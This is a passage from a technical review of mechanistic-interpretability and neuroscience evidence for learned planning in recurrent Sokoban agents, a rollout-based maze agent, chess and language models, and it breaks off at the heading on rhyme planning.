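In the experiments so far, researchers gave the agent extra time to think, but it may also gain time on its own. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, noticed that the agent often makes redundant moves at the start of a level, walking in a small loop and returning to where it was without touching a box. It makes fewer of these moves if it gets extra computation first. Taufeeque and colleagues call this behavior *pacing* and argue that the agent does it to get more time to plan.

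Their agent had no action for standing still, but by pacing in a loop it could get more ticks of computation without changing the puzzle. In their version of Sokoban, each step carries a penalty of 0.1 points, and a loop also delays every later reward. Pacing would therefore be worthwhile only on levels where the agent was about to make an irreversible mistake.

Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 loops on medium levels. Most began within the first five steps, when one wrong push can do the most damage. On hard levels, they compared each step in a loop with an ordinary step equally far into another episode. When a loop began, the decoded plan for the boxes had an F1 score of 51 percent, compared with 68 percent at ordinary steps. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and by 0.60 at ordinary steps. The plan also lengthened faster during loops, by 2.03 squares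 per step compared with 1.37.

The faster improvement is less telling than it seems. Plans at the start of a loop are worse, so they have more room to improve, and might have improved just as fast if the agent had walked somewhere useful. The low starting score is more interesting, because it suggests that the agent paces when its plan is poor. (It could also have learned to recognise the kind of board on which its plans tend to be poor.)

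Two further experiments tested whether the loops gave the agent useful time to think. In one, forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75 percent of the early loops. In the other, Taufeeque and colleagues waited until the agent was about to walk in a loop, then made it think for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60 percent of levels, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps as it would have made after the loop. The median solution in the training levels is 30 steps long. The result would be more convincing with a control that removed the loop without adding thinking steps. If the agent's later moves matched just as often, it hadn't needed the extra time.

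They also trained new agents that could stand still. The penalty for a move was always 0.1 points, while the penalty for standing still ranged from 0.1 down to 0.05. As the penalty for standing still fell, the agents stood still more often and walked in loops less. The total time they spent standing still and looping stayed about the same or fell slightly. This is good evidence that most loops are a form of waiting, since accidental loops should not disappear when the penalty for waiting falls. Some loops remained, and Taufeeque and colleagues accept that a few may be accidents.

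It is less clear that the agents weigh the penalty for taking time against its benefit. An agent that did so should wait longer when the penalty is halved, and these agents did not. They also solved fewer levels, 60 percent instead of 70, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. They may have learned in training to wait in certain situations without calculating how long would be best. Either way, DRC(3,3)'s own behaviour partly determines how long it plans before committing to a push, although nobody built in a way for it to choose when to simulate.

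### How the gain changes during training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. They trained new probes for each copy and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels it could solve when given five thinking steps. Copies with more accurate maps of future movement gained more from the extra time. The ability to improve a plan over the 15 ticks appeared in the same period.

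This fits the idea that the gain comes from the plan, but almost everything about an agent improves early in training, so two abilities could appear together without one depending on the other. The edits are much better evidence for the connection.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed their network for longer and measured how much more often it succeeded with eight thinking steps than with none. Most of the gain appeared within 70 million training steps, and it grew a little more until about 200 million. After that, it stayed about the same on the hard levels and slowly shrank on the medium ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had already reported that the gain shrank on the easier levels.

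One explanation for the fading is that learned responses gradually replace planning, as habit seems to have done in Adams's overtrained rats. An agent that has seen thousands of similar corners and corridors might recognise the right push without working out where it leads. It would then plan less, so extra time would be less useful.

Another possibility is that the agent plans as much as before but finishes sooner. If training makes paths grow faster or suppresses bad routes more quickly, the plan for a medium level could be ready before the first move. Hard levels would still need more ticks than the agent normally gets. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that the agent gets better at deciding when to pace on medium levels, so forced thinking steps add less to the time it already takes.

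The gain from extra thinking time could shrink without any change in how the agent thinks. Suppose that extra time lets the agent solve a fifth of the levels it would otherwise fail. When it fails 40 percent of levels, thinking steps add 8 percentage points to its success rate. Once it improves and fails only 20 percent, they add 4. Hard levels leave more room for improvement because the agent still fails more of them.

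Nobody has separated these explanations, but the experiments on fully trained agents count against the idea that direct responses completely replace planning. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the path channels of a network that had trained for 2 billion steps, long after the gain on medium levels had begun to fade. The edits still redirected its moves in most cases, but they should have had no effect if direct responses had replaced its plans. Its decoded plans also still grew over the first few steps of a level, so it had not simply learned to recognise a whole route immediately.

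Partial replacement is harder to rule out, because an agent that recognised more of its plan and worked out less would also finish sooner. If training made the network's first marks around each box and target longer and more accurate, the kernels that extend a path would have less to add.

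## How planning shares one network with other computations

An agent that recognises part of a route and works out the rest must do both in the same layers that encode the board and choose a move. A single brain or agent can combine planning with other computation in at least three ways.

One way to combine planning with other computations is to have two controllers, a planner and a store of cached values, with an arbiter that selects between them. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) describes the prevailing theories of reward-based learning in similar terms, with a goal-directed system in parts of the prefrontal cortex and the connected basal ganglia, and a habitual system further back or to the side. If that is right, damage to one system should leave the other working, and the lesion studies in rats fit this prediction. *Neural signatures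 of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* (2026), which reports recordings from two macaques during a two-step task, notes that details are scarce at the level of single neurons.

In another design, a single network chooses every action but can pause to simulate a sequence of actions, called a *rollout*, and receive the result as an extra input. Without the simulator, the network can still act, though perhaps less well.

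In DRC(3,3), the same units seem to do the planning and everything else. Its design has no planner or simulator that researchers could disconnect, so they can only look for a boundary between planning and other computations in what the network learned.

### A network that can stop to simulate

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built an agent that learns when to run rollouts. It moves around a 4-by-4 maze where leaving on one side means re-entering on the other. The walls and the goal change every 20 seconds. The agent has to find the hidden goal by exploring, and then return to it from random starting points as often as it can in the time left.

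The core of the agent is a recurrent network with 100 units. At each step it chooses one of four moves or a rollout. A move takes 400 milliseconds of the 20 seconds available, and a rollout takes 120. During a rollout, the network picks an action from its own policy, and a small predictor attached to the network forecasts where that action leads. The forecast determines the network's next input, as if the agent had really moved. This continues for up to eight imagined moves, or until the imagined path reaches the predicted goal location. The network then returns to its state before the rollout and receives two extra inputs, the list of imagined moves and a signal for whether they reached the goal.

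Jensen and colleagues built in this procedure and trained the predictor, so the planning is explicit. The network learned when to use the procedure and how to respond to the result over eight million training episodes. After training, about 30 percent of its steps were rollouts. It collected fewer rewards when rollouts were prevented, and also when the same number were run at random moments.

To see how a rollout affects the next move, Jensen and colleagues stopped the agent just after it first found the goal and sampled rollouts from that same situation until they had one that reached the goal and one that did not. The successful rollout made the agent more likely to take that rollout's first move, and the unsuccessful one made the agent less likely to take its first move. In another test, the more rollouts they forced the agent to run, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed to get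 back to the goal. The extra processing steps explain little of this improvement, because the benefit was much weaker when the network ran the rollouts but did not receive their results.

A series of rollouts could help because the network stores several imagined routes and picks the best, which would be search as Taufeeque and colleagues define it. Alternatively, each rollout could improve the policy slightly, so the next one starts from a better policy. Jensen and colleagues expect this gradual improvement to matter more, but they did not test whether the network can store several routes.

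This agent has a single policy, which it can follow immediately or first revise with a rollout. It has no separate habit system and no arbiter to weigh two sets of values. It still has to decide whether to plan, as an arbiter would, but planning is one of the actions it can choose. A DRC agent does something similar when it paces before its first push, using ordinary moves to gain time to plan.

### How well the simulating agent matches people and rats

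Jensen and colleagues also had 94 people play the maze task. To estimate how long each person thought before a move, they allowed for the time it takes to perceive the maze and respond, which they had measured in episodes that displayed the best path. People thought longer at the start of a return trip and when they were far from the goal, and the agent ran more rollouts in the same situations.

The agent matches people's thinking times much less closely on individual moves. When the researchers made the agent follow each person's moves, its probability of choosing a rollout correlated at 0.19 with the person's thinking time. Distance to the goal correlated more strongly, at 0.27, and controlling for it reduced the agent's correlation to 0.07. The agent shows that a network can learn to plan when planning is worth the time, and people's pauses follow the same broad pattern, but the agent's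 choices explain little about why a person paused at one junction and not another.

Jensen and colleagues looked for neural evidence by reanalysing recordings from rats in a similar maze. When a rat pauses, place cells in its hippocampus often fire in a sequence that traces a path, an event called *replay*. These paths avoided walls and passed through the goal more often than chance would predict. The rat's next move also matched the first step of a replay more often when the replay reached the goal. This difference was not clear on trips where the rat could not know where the reward was.

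A rat that already knew the way might replay the right path and take it even if the replay had no effect. Jensen and colleagues therefore looked at pauses with at least three replays. Later replays were more likely to reach the goal, although the rat had not moved between them. The evidence was stronger for the third replay ($p = 0.009$) than for the second ($p = 0.068$). Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that part of this increase could arise if rats tend to stop replaying once they have found a good path.

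Replay probably does more than support planning. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After people saw the outcome, replay favoured paths they had visited less in the recent past, which the researchers interpret as preserving memories. Even a simulator that is distinguishable from the rest of the brain may therefore serve purposes other than planning.

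### Fast learning without a simulator

Jensen and colleagues' agent builds on a theory that does not require a simulator. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) proposed that dopamine gradually trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex by model-free learning. The trained network can then learn quickly through its activity, without changing its connections. This is a form of *meta-learning*, in which one learning procedure produces another. In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Li and Mattar (2022) describe the two procedures as a model-free algorithm in the striatum that changes connections and a model-based algorithm that runs in the activity of the prefrontal network.

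Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network in this way on the two-step task. Although the training was model-free, the network's choices showed the pattern expected of a model-based planner.

The pattern does not prove that the network predicted where its choices would lead. Like one of Akam and colleagues' simulated agents, it could keep a running belief about which screen is currently the good one, a fact it cannot observe directly. Suppose that the good screen pays out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. If the network starts undecided and then wins on screen *b*, the probability that *b* is the good screen becomes

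$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

The network can then apply a fixed rule, "choose B when *b* is probably good". The rule works because B usually leads to *b*, but the network does not have to represent that fact when it chooses. A recurrent network seems well suited to this strategy because it can hold the belief in memory and has a long training period in which to learn the rule.

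Animals may do something similar. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (2024) reports a two-step experiment in which rewards made animals choose the action that usually led to the rewarded state, as expected if they were planning. Activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons at the moment of the outcome did not change the next choice, although control tests confirmed that the manipulations worked. A reward in one state also lowered the dopamine response when the animal reached the other state on the next trial. This fits the animal having a single belief about which state is good, because evidence for one state would then be evidence against the other.

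These results support Wang and colleagues' view that trial-by-trial learning can happen without dopamine changing the connections. They fit less well with a summary of the theory by DeepMind, the AI company behind the research, in which dopamine also conveys information about a task's structure and so helps the network adapt quickly.

*Understanding dual process cognition* uses a two-step task in which the transitions sometimes reverse. A cue signals each reversal, so a network could learn one rule for each cue. A more demanding test would change the transition probabilities to values that never occurred in training, so no learned rule would fit them.

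Evidence that two learning processes share the same tissue comes from a task that needs no planning. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023), mice learned to follow rewards that switched between options. Their improvement across sessions depended on a form of synaptic change in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex. Expert mice no longer needed that change to adjust from trial to trial, but they still needed the region to be active. Blocking the synaptic change therefore separated two processes in the same region. Planning may likewise be separable from the rest of a network even though it has no location of its own.

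### What "distributed" can mean

Planning in DRC(3,3) could be "distributed" in three senses. It could be spread over many units and layers. It could lack internal boundaries, with no part that only predicts, only stores the plan or only evaluates it. The units that plan could also do work unrelated to planning. A system can have one of these properties without the others. MuZero's world model, for instance, is spread over many units, but it is separate from the search that uses it.

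Planning in the Sokoban agent is spread across the network's layers. Of the 20 box path channels that Taufeeque and colleagues identified, nine are in the bottom layer, seven in the middle and four in the top. But all eight next-action channels, which turn the plan into a move, are in the top layer.

In Bush and colleagues' network, probes could read the plan about equally well from all three layers, but editing the plan had different effects depending on the layer. For box routes, the advantage of the probe's vectors over random ones grew from 25 percentage points in the bottom layer to 77 in the top. For the agent's path, the advantage hardly grew, which suggests that the increase for box routes isn't simply due to the network having less opportunity to undo an edit made close to the output.

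The levels with a corridor that must stay open suggest more specific roles for the layers. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts in or just after the middle layer, and that the top layer updates box routes without checking them against the agent's path. These inferences are tentative because they are based on which edits succeeded, and nobody has traced the connections that would do the checking.

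### Model, plan and evaluation in the same weights

Taufeeque and colleagues list four things that a search algorithm needs. The table shows how MuZero meets each need and which parts of DRC(3,3) come closest to meeting it.

| What search needs | MuZero | DRC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|
| A representation of states | A learned state at each point in the tree | Activity at each square in the path channels |
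| A transition model | A separate learned network | Plan-extension kernels |
| A way to decide what to explore next | A formula that combines a learned policy with the values found so far | Larger weights for going straight than for turning |
| A way to choose at the end | Values passed back up the tree | Competition between the strengths of paths |

An experimenter can query MuZero's model for the result of a move without affecting the agent's choice. An experimenter can also keep the model and replace the search, as Hamrick and colleagues did when they substituted breadth-first search. In DRC(3,3), an experimenter cannot query the model without also changing the plan, because the kernel that predicts where a push will take a box also writes the next push into the plan. The activity at the new square represents both the box's predicted position and a possible next push from there. The same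 kernel also carries back the negative values that erase a bad path.

Planning in DRC(3,3) has few internal boundaries, but choosing between routes is at least partly separate from building them. Different directions compete through a distinct set of connections, and paths still formed when Taufeeque and colleagues removed those connections.

### What erasing the stored plan shows

It is harder to test whether the units used for planning are also used for other computations. Taufeeque and colleagues separately measured how much the agent depended on information stored in the 59 path channels and in the other 37 channels.

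A channel combines information from earlier steps with what the network computes from the current board. Setting the channels to zero throughout would have removed both, and the agent could have failed for reasons unrelated to planning. When the researchers replaced the whole hidden state with its average value at the start of every step, the agent could not solve any levels.

The researchers therefore erased only what a channel had carried over from the previous step. The channel could still respond to the current board and to the intact channels, but it could not store a plan from one move to the next. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the 37 other channels. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced the rate by 41.3 percent, about four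 times the effect of erasing the 37 other channels.

This is strong evidence that the path channels hold most of what the agent needs to remember about its route. It does not show that the other 37 channels play no part in planning, because the test affects only memory. The targets are visible at every step, so erasing the past of a channel that marks them has almost no effect, even though the network builds paths backwards from those targets. The test would also barely affect a channel that checked for conflicts again on every tick.

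One of the 37 channels, for example, responds mainly to boxes, targets and the agent's future positions. Taufeeque and colleagues counted it among the channels that mark objects, and in their notes they call it very important because removing it changed 18 of 20 levels.

The test also cannot show that path channels do nothing except plan. The lesion studies in rats are more informative here, because damage to one part of the striatum impairs planning while damage to another impairs habit. The Sokoban experiment makes only half of this comparison. It would be more convincing if erasing the path channels spared decisions that need no plan, such as pushing a box one square onto a target, and if other damage impaired those decisions but left the plan intact.

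### Channels with more than one job

Many channels do not fit into a single category. Of the 59 path channels, 29 combine several directions, and a few of these seem to hold other information too. One responds to possible paths to the targets, but also to boxes, walls and the agent's next positions. Another represents future movements, but its activity at the outer walls also rises steadily during the episode, which may track elapsed time. A third has a square that may track the number of steps or the agent's value estimate. These descriptions are informal, and the researchers put question marks after some of them.

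The 21 unlabelled channels may also be involved in planning. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict these channels' activity from the current contents of the board, the average correlation was only 15.5 percent. Adding future movements and the next action raised it to 40.2 percent. For the channels that mark objects, the same addition raised the correlation only from 70.7 to 76.7 percent. (The paper's text says that the board alone gave correlations below 20 percent for every channel, but its table of averages contradicts this.) The unlabelled channels therefore seem to carry some information about the future, though it could be no more than the next move.

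To set the next-action channels, the network picks out the direction stored at the agent's square, partly by subtracting the box path channels from the agent path channels and partly by using a signal that marks where the agent is. The path channels for each direction also suppress the next-action channels for the other directions.

The final stage, which turns the network's decision into a move, is not specific to planning, because a network that relied entirely on heuristics would need one too. Even within this stage, one channel has two functions. It marks the agent's position on the first tick, which helps the other next-action channels locate the right square, and it represents the action "left" on the last tick.

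Heuristics may also share the path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute some of the negative activity in the short-term channels to heuristics that keep boxes out of dead ends. This could explain why the team's 2024 attempts to make the agent trap a box often failed. In that case, an edit would add the push to the plan, but a heuristic that responds to nearby walls would cancel it without predicting anything.

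The agent could also have resisted because it worked out the consequences, or because the edit changed only one square and left the rest of the old plan in place. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by editing the entire route and comparing traps that are obvious from the neighbouring squares with traps that become apparent only several pushes later. If the agent relies on a heuristic, it should avoid the obvious traps but walk into the distant ones.

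Planning for the boxes and for the agent may also be partly separate. Bush and colleagues concluded from their edits that their network uses different mechanisms for the two. The weights that Taufeeque and colleagues examined suggest a smaller difference, because the extension kernels for the agent's path work much like those for boxes and only find the walks between pushes. This looks more like one method used for both than two unrelated methods, although the two groups' networks could differ.

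The network uses its plan to choose moves, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably also calculates its value estimate from the plan, by counting active squares in the path channels. The training algorithm relies on that estimate, so the path channels would have affected what the agent learned as well as what it did.

### How far the plan is separable

The stored plan is the easiest part of planning in DRC(3,3) to separate from the network's other computations. Researchers can locate it, edit it and erase much of it while the rest of the network keeps running. The process that builds the plan is much harder to isolate, because the same kernels predict, extend and erase, and they act on channels that also carry other information. Any boundary between planning and the rest of the network would therefore run through individual channels.

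DRC(3,3) also has no equivalent of the rollout option in Jensen and colleagues' agent. Its extension kernels run on every tick, whether or not the next move requires foresight. To find out what planning contributes to a move, an experimenter has to artificially create a version without planning.

### Measuring planning's share in one decision

In Jensen and colleagues' agent, the comparison is fairly simple. Let $\pi_{\text{result}}$ be the action probabilities after a rollout, and $\pi_{\text{blank}}$ the probabilities after the same rollout if the network does not receive the result. The contribution of that rollout is the measure introduced earlier, applied to these two policies:

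$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi_{\text{result}}(a) - \pi_{\text{blank}}(a)\right|$$

If the agent would go up with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.3 without the rollout's result, and the result changes these to 0.2 and 0.6, then $C$ is 0.3. Comparing against the blank rollout is better than comparing against the policy before the rollout, because an extra processing step can change the policy by itself. Rollouts are random, so an experimenter would need to average over many of them. The measure would miss any implicit planning that the recurrent network does without a rollout.

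The nearest equivalent for DRC(3,3) is to erase the path channels' contents just before a move. But the network then has three ticks to start rebuilding the plan before it acts, so the change in its action probabilities would show how much the move depended on earlier planning, but not how much it depended on planning done in those ticks. Even a change of zero would be ambiguous, because a heuristic might have picked the same move once the plan was gone.

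A better approach would be to test how a distant fact affects the decision. Researchers could take a level and make a copy in which an extra wall closes a route several pushes away. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the agent's action probabilities on the two boards, calculated in the same way as $C$. The researchers would then show the agent the board with the extra wall again, but hold the path channels at the values they had without it. Call the remaining difference $\Delta_{\text{held}}$. The share of the wall's effect that depends on the path channels is

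$$S = 1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{held}}}{\Delta}$$

Suppose that the wall lowers the probability of pushing right from 0.9 to 0.2, but only to 0.76 when the path channels are held fixed. The drop shrinks from 0.7 to 0.14, so the share of the wall's effect that depends on changes in the path channels is 0.8. The other fifth could come from a heuristic that responds to the wall or from planning outside the path channels. As a control, the researchers would hold the same number of other channels fixed to see how much of the result comes from disrupting the network.

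The answer would apply only to that wall. When choosing the same move, the agent might respond to a wall two squares away mostly through a heuristic, and to one ten squares away almost entirely through its path channels. The share of planning in a single decision can therefore differ for each consequence that might affect it.

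## How planning differs between architectures, tasks and model sizes

If planning comes in degrees, agents with different designs should differ in how far ahead and how well they plan, even when they train on the same puzzle. We can check this in Sokoban because Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. both repeated parts of their work on DRC(3,3) with other Sokoban networks. The evidence from other games and from language models is harder to compare, partly because researchers there mean different things by "planning".

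### Nine updates arranged in different ways

DRC(9,1) makes nine layer updates before each move, the same number as DRC(3,3), by running nine layers once each. DRC(1,9) runs a single layer nine times, and DRC(1,1) makes one update. A ResNet passes the board once through a long series of layers.

The gain in the table is how many percentage points more of the medium levels an agent solves when it gets thinking steps before acting. Taufeeque's group trained the networks that the table lists at 2 billion steps, and gave the recurrent ones six thinking steps. Bush's group trained the others and gave the recurrent ones five.

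| Agent | Training steps | New easy levels solved (%) | Gain from thinking | Where probes find a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 250 million | 97.3 | positive | all three layers |
| DRC(9,1) | 100 million | 94.2 | 5.3 | layers 6 to 9 |
| DRC(1,9) | 100 million | 84.9 | 0.8 | its only layer |
| ResNet, 24 blocks | 250 million | – | none possible | best in the middle layers |
| DRC(3,3) | 2 billion | 99.3 | 4.7 | all three layers |
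| DRC(1,1) | 2 billion | 89.4 | 5.8 | its only layer, mainly for the near future |
| ResNet, 9 blocks | 2 billion | 97.9 | none possible | spread over its layers |

We can't rank all seven from these figures, because training length makes a large difference. Taufeeque's DRC(3,3) solved 95.4 percent of the easy test levels after 100 million steps, only slightly more than DRC(9,1) did after the same amount of training in the other group's set-up.

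DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) are easier to compare, because Bush's group trained them in the same way for the same time. DRC(9,1) solved more levels and gained much more from thinking steps, although both networks make nine updates per move. One likely reason is that DRC(9,1) has nine layers with separate weights, so each layer can specialise, whereas DRC(1,9) uses the same weights for all nine updates. With only one network of each kind, some of the difference could be due to chance.

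Bush and colleagues found a plan in both agents. In DRC(1,9), probes read the maps of future movement far better from the memory than from the board, and the maps became more accurate during thinking steps. Edits to the agent's path usually redirected the agent. Edits to a box's route worked less often, but still much more often than random edits. So DRC(1,9) improves its plan when it has more time, though the extra time hardly helps it solve more levels. A small gain from extra thinking time is therefore poor evidence that an agent doesn't plan.

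The layers of DRC(9,1) are more specialized than those of DRC(3,3). Probes could reliably read the box pushes in layers 6 to 8 and the agent's steps in layers 8 and 9. Edits to a box's route worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probe was slightly more accurate at layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network computes the boxes' routes by layer 6 and the agent's steps in later layers. The edits had to be four times as strong as in DRC(3,3). The network also took more moves to form a plan, as expected when each layer runs only once per move.

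### A weaker planner of the same kind

DRC(1,1) is the best evidence that planning in these agents varies in depth. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to read its planned box pushes, with an F1 score of 72.3 percent. The probe predicted pushes in the near future well but distant ones less well than the corresponding probe for DRC(3,3). The plan became longer and more accurate during thinking steps, as it does in DRC(3,3). Thinking steps also removed about 60 percent of the loops that DRC(1,1) walks at the start of levels, compared with 75 percent for DRC(3,3).

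On medium levels, DRC(1,1) benefits more than DRC(3,3) from thinking when the gain is measured in percentage points, but less when it is measured as a share of the levels each agent had failed. DRC(1,1)'s success rate rose from 28.1 to 33.9 percent, and DRC(3,3)'s from 76.6 to 81.3 percent. Because DRC(1,1) had many more failures to correct, its net gain is only about 8 percent of the levels it had failed, compared with 20 percent for DRC(3,3). On hard levels, the corresponding figures are 2 and 12 percent.

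Extra thinking steps helped DRC(3,3) solve levels with longer solutions, but they did not do this for DRC(1,1), which apparently has the same kind of plan but can't extend it as far. Some of this weakness may come from training, since Taufeeque's team could not reproduce the learning curve that Guez and colleagues had reported for DRC(1,1), and the team's training runs were less stable.

Even networks with the same design can differ. Of the four additional DRC(3,3) networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, three had five long-term path channels and one had two, according to the automatic labels. If these counts are right, the network with two may have more trouble on levels where many boxes cross paths, because long-term channels hold the later pushes. Testing this would show whether differences in storage affect planning.

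### A network without memory

A ResNet carries nothing over from one move to the next, so it has to compute any plan from scratch each time. Taufeeque and colleagues could still read planned box pushes from the combined activations of all layers in their 9-block ResNet, with an F1 score of 84.5 percent and about 80 percent accuracy 50 steps ahead. The best single layer gave only 63.9 percent, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan. Because the network recomputes the plan at every move, the plan did not improve over the course of an episode.

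Bush and colleagues followed the plan through the layers of a 24-block ResNet. The map of box pushes became more accurate until about layer 10, and the map of the agent's steps until about layer 16. In one level, the plan at layer 1 sent two boxes to the same target. The upper box could reach no other target, and by layer 10 the plan sent the lower box elsewhere. Editing the plan also redirected the agent. For both maps, this worked best at the first layer, even though the probes were more accurate at later layers.

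The layers of a ResNet can therefore do some of what repeated ticks do in a DRC, with each layer improving on the plan from the layer before. A ResNet shows fewer signs of planning than a DRC, partly because some of the tests require memory. Without memory, a ResNet cannot use thinking steps or gain time by walking in a loop, but it may still plan as much within a single move.

Success on harder levels gives a fairer comparison. After 1 billion training steps, Taufeeque's ResNet solved 95.4 percent of easy test levels and 50.0 percent of medium ones. DRC(3,3) reached the same score on easy levels after only 100 million steps, when it solved 47.9 percent of medium ones. Up to that point, recurrence seems mainly to have made learning faster. Later, once each network solved 97.9 percent of easy levels, DRC(3,3) solved 66.6 percent of medium ones and the ResNet solved 59.4 percent. The two networks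 differ in size as well as memory, since the ResNet has more than twice as many weights.

### The same design on other tasks

How far an agent plans also depends on the task. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested DRC(3,3) on puzzles that people had designed, many of them larger than its training levels. With its final layers replaced by probes, as in the later test on large boards, it solved 221 of 486 puzzles no larger than 10 by 10 and 64 of 484 that were longer than this in both directions. (Larger puzzles also tend to have more boxes, so size is not the only difference.)

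In most collections, a few thinking steps helped slightly and further ones did not. The agent needed 128 steps to solve one level and could no longer solve another when given 32 or more. The team also built levels where boxes must go through a long zigzag corridor. The agent solved these on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. Waiting was enough in the shorter corridors described earlier but not here, probably because stored paths fade with distance. How deeply the agent plans thus depends on how far a path can reach as well as on the time available.

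A long plan is less useful in Mini PacMan than in Sokoban. The agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, and a power pill lets it eat the ghosts for the next 20 turns. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) agent on this game and first looked for a map of all its future steps, as they had in Sokoban, but found little evidence of one. Probes did better when predicting only which squares the agent would visit within 16 moves.

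The decoded paths often ended at a pill or at a ghost the agent could eat, so the plans varied in length. The agent also changed large parts of its plan and seemed to consider several plans at once. Because a 16-move limit does not match such plans, the probes' modest scores may understate how well the network represents them. Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary, and they did not edit the plan to see whether the agent would follow the change.

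### Whether planning makes an agent easier to predict

The distinction between explicit and implicit planning could matter to anyone who has to predict what an agent will do. Chung, Niekum and Krueger tested this in their 2024 comparison of explicit planners, implicit planners and non-planners. They predicted agents' actions from their internal states, using the plan itself for explicit planners and the network's activations for the others, and also by running the agents in a learned model of the environment.

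The plans of explicit planners were much more informative about future actions than the activations of the other agents. A poor learned model also affected action predictions based on plans less than those based on simulation. The results were more mixed for predicting future events.

An agent can be easier to predict without planning more or better. Bush and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that DRC agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban, even though MuZero has an explicit model and search. MuZero is easier for an observer to predict because its designers know where the plan is and what form it has. Researchers have since located the plan in DRC(3,3), so predictions from its activations might now be better than they were in 2024.

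### Foraging and chess

The grid-shaped memory of a DRC makes its plan unusually easy to find. Bush and colleagues note that other agents, such as those controlling simulated robots, are unlikely to store facts about a place at a matching position in the network. Researchers would then have to probe a whole layer at once.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* looks for implicit planning in a much less tidy task, ForageWorld. Recurrent agents search a large, partly visible area for food patches that run out, while avoiding predators. "Implicit planning" here means organised, planning-like behaviour that arises from the recurrent network's activity, without a separate memory or world model. The study supports its claim of implicit planning by analysing behaviour and network activity together, much as neuroscientists do with foraging animals.

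This kind of analysis can show that a network's activity predicts where the agent will go. But an agent that remembers a good patch and heads straight for it would also have such activity, even if it never compared that patch with another. Researchers would have to edit the predicted destination to test whether it guides the agent, and then change the food or the danger along the way to test whether the agent considers consequences.

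For chess, evidence from interventions dates from 2024, when Jenner and colleagues' *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without its usual tree search. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. Disturbing the network's activity at squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on its choice of current move.

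Looking two turns ahead is short compared with the 50 steps in Sokoban, though a turn in chess usually involves many more alternatives. Leela's network learned from games that the full program played with search, so it is a real case of Guez and colleagues' thought experiment about a network that imitates a planning program. Its training involved plenty of background planning, but what it learned includes some look-ahead when choosing a move. Bush and colleagues point out that the chess study does not investigate a wider capacity to plan.

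### Words that a language model has not yet written

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a good choice often depends on what comes later. For example, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used this to look for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Given a description of somebody who handles financial records, the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next.

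Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for *latent planning*, which happens in the model's activations instead of in written text. In forward planning, the model has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes it to write suitable words in between. Reading the later word from the activations is not enough to show planning, because a model that always continues 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many tokens ahead but doesn't need to plan.

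Only the model with 14 billion weights reliably chose "an" when it was needed. The two smallest models always wrote "a", which is more common, and the 8-billion model did better than the 4-billion one. In a similar task about "is" and "are", models with fewer than 14 billion weights could work out that one dog remained and still write "there are 1 dog", so the problem was not that they didn't know the answer.

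Hanna and Ameisen then broke the models' activity down into *features*, each of which ideally stands for one concept, and traced how these influenced the next token. In the model with 14 billion weights, a feature for "accountant" activated others that made "an" more likely. Switching off such planning features made the models that had chosen "an" correctly do worse. Where a model had failed, multiplying the features' activity by five made it much more likely to write "an", including in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Doing the same to random features did not help.

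The edits had almost no effect when the right answer was "a", probably because the model would write "a" by default. The measure $C$ introduced earlier would therefore be close to zero in these cases.

### Partial planning or unreliable planning

Hanna and Ameisen call the mechanisms in the 4- and 8-billion-weight models *nascent*. This could mean that the models plan to a limited degree, or plan fully on some sentences but not on others. When these models failed to write "an", they had far fewer planning features active than when they succeeded. The smallest models seldom had any active, while the 14-billion-weight model had many whether it succeeded or failed.

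The averages fit both explanations. To distinguish them, researchers could measure the total activity of the planning features on each sentence. If most sentences had either almost none or a lot, the mid-sized models would be planning on some sentences and not others. If the activity was spread evenly, and "an" became more likely as it rose, planning would contribute by degrees to each choice. Stronger features do make "an" more likely, but this doesn't settle the question, because the features could still be active only some of the time.

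A more basic problem is that these tests do not show planning in the sense used for Sokoban, which involves comparing different continuations by their consequences. When a model writes "an" because "accountant" is coming, a future action influences the present one, but the model may be more like the delivery robot, which follows a stored route without evaluating it.

### Planning a rhyme

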